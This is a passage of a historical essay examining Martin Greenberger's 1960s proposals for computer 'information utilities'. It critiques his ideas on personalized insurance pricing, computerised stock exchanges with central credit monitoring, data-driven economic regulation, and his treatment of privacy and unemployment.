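Insurers in 1964 sold a small number of fixed plans. Greenberger proposed putting all the actuarial figures into a central computer, with terminals in the field offices, so that the company could price a policy for each customer. Customers could then adjust their cover as their children grew up or retirement approached. Equitable Life was reportedly planning something in this direction, with 114 typewriter terminals, costing about $12 million over five years. Greenberger suggested that if agents proved unnecessary, the computer might sell policies itself through "persuasive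 discourse with the customer".

He calculated that about half the customers, "the less risky half", would get better rates than competitors with fixed plans could offer. These customers would gradually move to the new insurer, which could then cut its rates again.

Greenberger did not discuss the other half. An insurer might have a hundred customers, fifty of whom claim an average of $100 a year and fifty an average of $200. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone $150, leaving expenses aside. A rival that can tell them apart offers the safer fifty a policy at $110, and they leave. The first insurer must then raise its premium to $200 or lose money. The riskier fifty pay a third more than before, although they are no more likely to claim.

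In this example, better pricing moves the cost from one group to the other without reducing total claims. The result is harsher if claims are concentrated among a few people. If ninety customers cost $100 each and ten cost $600 each, the shared premium is again $150, but once the ninety have left, the ten must pay $600, four times as much.

Greenberger might have answered that this is fair. He disliked "grouping of essentially different risk categories" under one premium, and a careful driver may object to paying for a reckless one. That answer is weaker for someone with an inherited illness, who did nothing to raise the risk and may have bought insurance to share it. Greenberger makes neither argument, and his essay mentions risky customers only as the people the new insurer's competitors would be left with.

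### "More than a bit Orwellian"

His plan for the stock market was more ambitious. Some people who knew the New York Stock Exchange well believed that a computer could replace its floor specialists, the members who traded in particular shares to keep the market orderly. In Greenberger's plan, every investor would have a "seat" on a computerised exchange. An information utility would take the orders, make the market and collect the commissions, and investors would not even need brokers.

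The exchange would also connect to a central credit system. For everyday shopping, a customer would put a card called a "money key" into a terminal, and the system would check his balance and record the sale. His wages and dividends would go into the same account. When he ordered shares, the computer could first check his credit and more closely monitor how much he was borrowing to buy them.

Greenberger conceded that computer-managed markets combined with computer-regulated credit "may sound more than a bit Orwellian", but he considered the potential for good "enormous". He wrote that unregulated borrowing to buy shares had been one of the chief causes of the fall in stock prices in May 1962, and that heavy borrowing had contributed to the crash of 1929. He suggested that with much wider, mechanised control of credit, the country might come close to stabilising its economy.

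Someone who calls a system Orwellian is worried about who watches whom, and a steadier economy doesn't address that worry. The benefit also doesn't require recording everybody's groceries, because a regulator needs to see only loans for buying shares to catch investors who borrow too much. Greenberger's two crashes at most justify a far narrower system than the one he described, and they don't show what a customer could do if the computer wrongly refused him credit.

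### Regulation by data

McCarthy's utility sold computing to its subscribers, and Greenberger's would also sell the data it collected from them. It could charge a shop for handling a sale electronically, then sell the data from that sale to someone else. Researchers would no longer need door-to-door surveys, since they could order studies drawn from the utility's files. As more daily activity was recorded, companies and governments would use these studies in their planning. He thought it no "mere flight of fancy" that the data would one day feed "directly into decision mechanisms that regulate the economy and the activity of companies".

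A mechanism that regulates an economy from its own data would be a major test of Wiener's warning about machines that follow their instructions literally. As a partial safeguard, Greenberger suggested that designers could simulate a service such as the automated exchange and correct it before anyone relied on it, because a design error there could cost millions of dollars. He also recommended using the simulated exchange to "persuade the doubtful and the wary", which would make it a sales demonstration as well.

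The risks Greenberger named were design errors, overloaded machines, wasteful programming, excessive borrowing and fraud. He thought a computer could police fraud "quietly and without danger of corruption". He never mentioned privacy. He said that brokers and specialists might become unnecessary, but he described only thieves as unemployed, because there would be no cash left to steal.

He meant that as a joke, but unemployment was a serious subject at the time. Paschkis and Diebold had argued over it in 1961. Mamo describes a manifesto of April 1964, "The Triple Revolution", whose signatories held that military spending was driving technology that put people out of work, and that minorities suffered most. It came out too late for Greenberger to answer it in a May magazine, but the worry was not new. That December, Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science (1964), printed an article by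 an author less confident than Greenberger, who welcomed the new technological society but saw "reason to be apprehensive, if not alarmed" about the transition to it.

### The papers of 1965

Greenberger worked through the practical difficulties of the money key in an article for bankers that Computers and Automation printed in April 1965. One of his Sloan School working papers has the same title, *Banking and the information utility* (1965). Checking a distant account was too expensive when someone was only buying a newspaper, so customers might also carry a "money card" that stored a small balance. A criminal who rigged the shop's device to add money instead of subtracting it would have a counterfeiting machine "unparalleled in the annals of crime".

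He also mentioned confidentiality, in a single sentence. The system would keep a complete history of each customer's transactions, along with data on future earnings, and these records would be open to people with authority to see them and "inaccessible to others". This went further than in 1964, when he described the same kind of records without saying that anyone should be kept out. He still didn't say who would grant the authority, or whether a customer could refuse to have his data sold.

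The article includes his account of the 1961 lectures. He recalled McCarthy discussing time-sharing, Licklider urging immediate work on interactive computers, and Fano discussing the automated library. He wrote that computer users had listened, but that managements in the computer and communication industries "were yet to be convinced" that a vast new market was coming. He did not name Snow or Wiener. This selection, which may reflect his audience of bankers, makes the lectures sound like an early and unsuccessful sales pitch.

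In *The Two Sides of Time Sharing*, also from 1965, Greenberger considered discussing "the good and the bad" of the technology but decided against it. He wrote that such debates were healthy but premature, like the Harvard sweatshirts that some three-year-olds wear, and ended by saying that the discussion would mean something only after people had spent some time developing uses for the new systems. He may have meant the technical quarrel over whether time-sharing was worth its cost, rather than its effects on society. If he did mean society, his timing is hard to defend, because that same spring he was telling bankers of their "urgent need to stake out a claim", and companies would have built their systems by the time he thought the debate should begin.

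He instead chose the system and the user as the two sides, and explained them with the tool counter in an aircraft factory. A clerk who first serves the customers wanting the fewest tools shortens the average wait, but a mechanic who needs many tools waits longer and resents it. Greenberger observed that a system's designers usually aim to help the average user "rather than the individual user". He could have used the same reasoning to see the problem with personalized insurance, where a better deal for many customers hides a worse one for the rest.

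Greenberger supported his optimism with a story about electricity. New York had at first required a gas light beside every electric one in case the electricity failed, but very few of the gas lights were ever needed. The story is a fair reply to doubts that time-sharing would work, but it doesn't address fears about the consequences if it did.

### From dangers to design

By 1966 he was writing directly about the dangers. His article *The Uses of Computers in Organizations* appeared in September 1966 in *Information*, a special issue of Scientific American that McCarthy introduced. The Sloan School working paper *Computer in the organization* (1966) is probably a version of it.

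Most of the article describes systems already in use, including one at the Lockheed Missiles and Space Company that collected data from more than 200 factory stations and tracked over 200,000 items. The system saved millions of dollars and eliminated hundreds of jobs. It also gathered detailed information about what workers were doing, and Greenberger reported "an eruption of resentment". The resentment subsided after Lockheed restricted management's use of the data, started training programmes and found other work for the displaced workers.

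Near the end he listed the dangers that others had written about: a cult of the machine, handing too much over to computers, excessive faith in their numbers, invasion of privacy by industry or government, and crime. He called these possibilities real, and compared computer scientists' position to that of nuclear physicists after the discovery of uranium fission. The 1964 essay has no such list. A difference of audience doesn't easily explain the omission, since *The Atlantic* was also a magazine for general readers. His concern had grown, or at least he now thought it belonged in print.

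His conclusions had changed less. He wrote that the dangers came from how people might use the computer, which "remains under human control", and that preventing abuse was "an important part of the design problem". Lockheed doesn't fit this claim about design very well, because management calmed the workers there with promises about data and jobs, none of which required a better-designed computer. The physicists fit it even less, since good reactor design did not stop governments from building bombs.

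He also saw no reason to expect "massive unemployment". This was a pointed claim to make in *Scientific American*, whose publisher, Gerard Piel, had signed "The Triple Revolution". According to Mamo, a national commission took a similar view that year and blamed unemployment on failures of policy rather than technology. But it also found that unskilled and minority workers were suffering most, whereas Greenberger wrote only that job descriptions "may change drastically".

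The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, published Greenberger's 16-page paper *The Computer--Hero or Villain?* (1967). According to RAND's abstract, the truth lies somewhere between the computer as a boon to civilisation and as a "despoiler of humanistic values", and the result depends on how intelligently people use it. The abstract's examples are hopeful: performance statistics that would improve teaching if educators interpreted them properly, and an information system that would help researchers cope with too many publications.

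Other RAND papers of the time took up harder questions. Maron (1966), in *Computers and Our Future*, asked how to evaluate the computer's social and moral implications and how people might change some of the consequences. Ware (1967), in *The Computer in Your Future*, expected computers to move whole blocks of jobs from one industry to another and to make retraining a way of life for everyone except those retiring before 1972.
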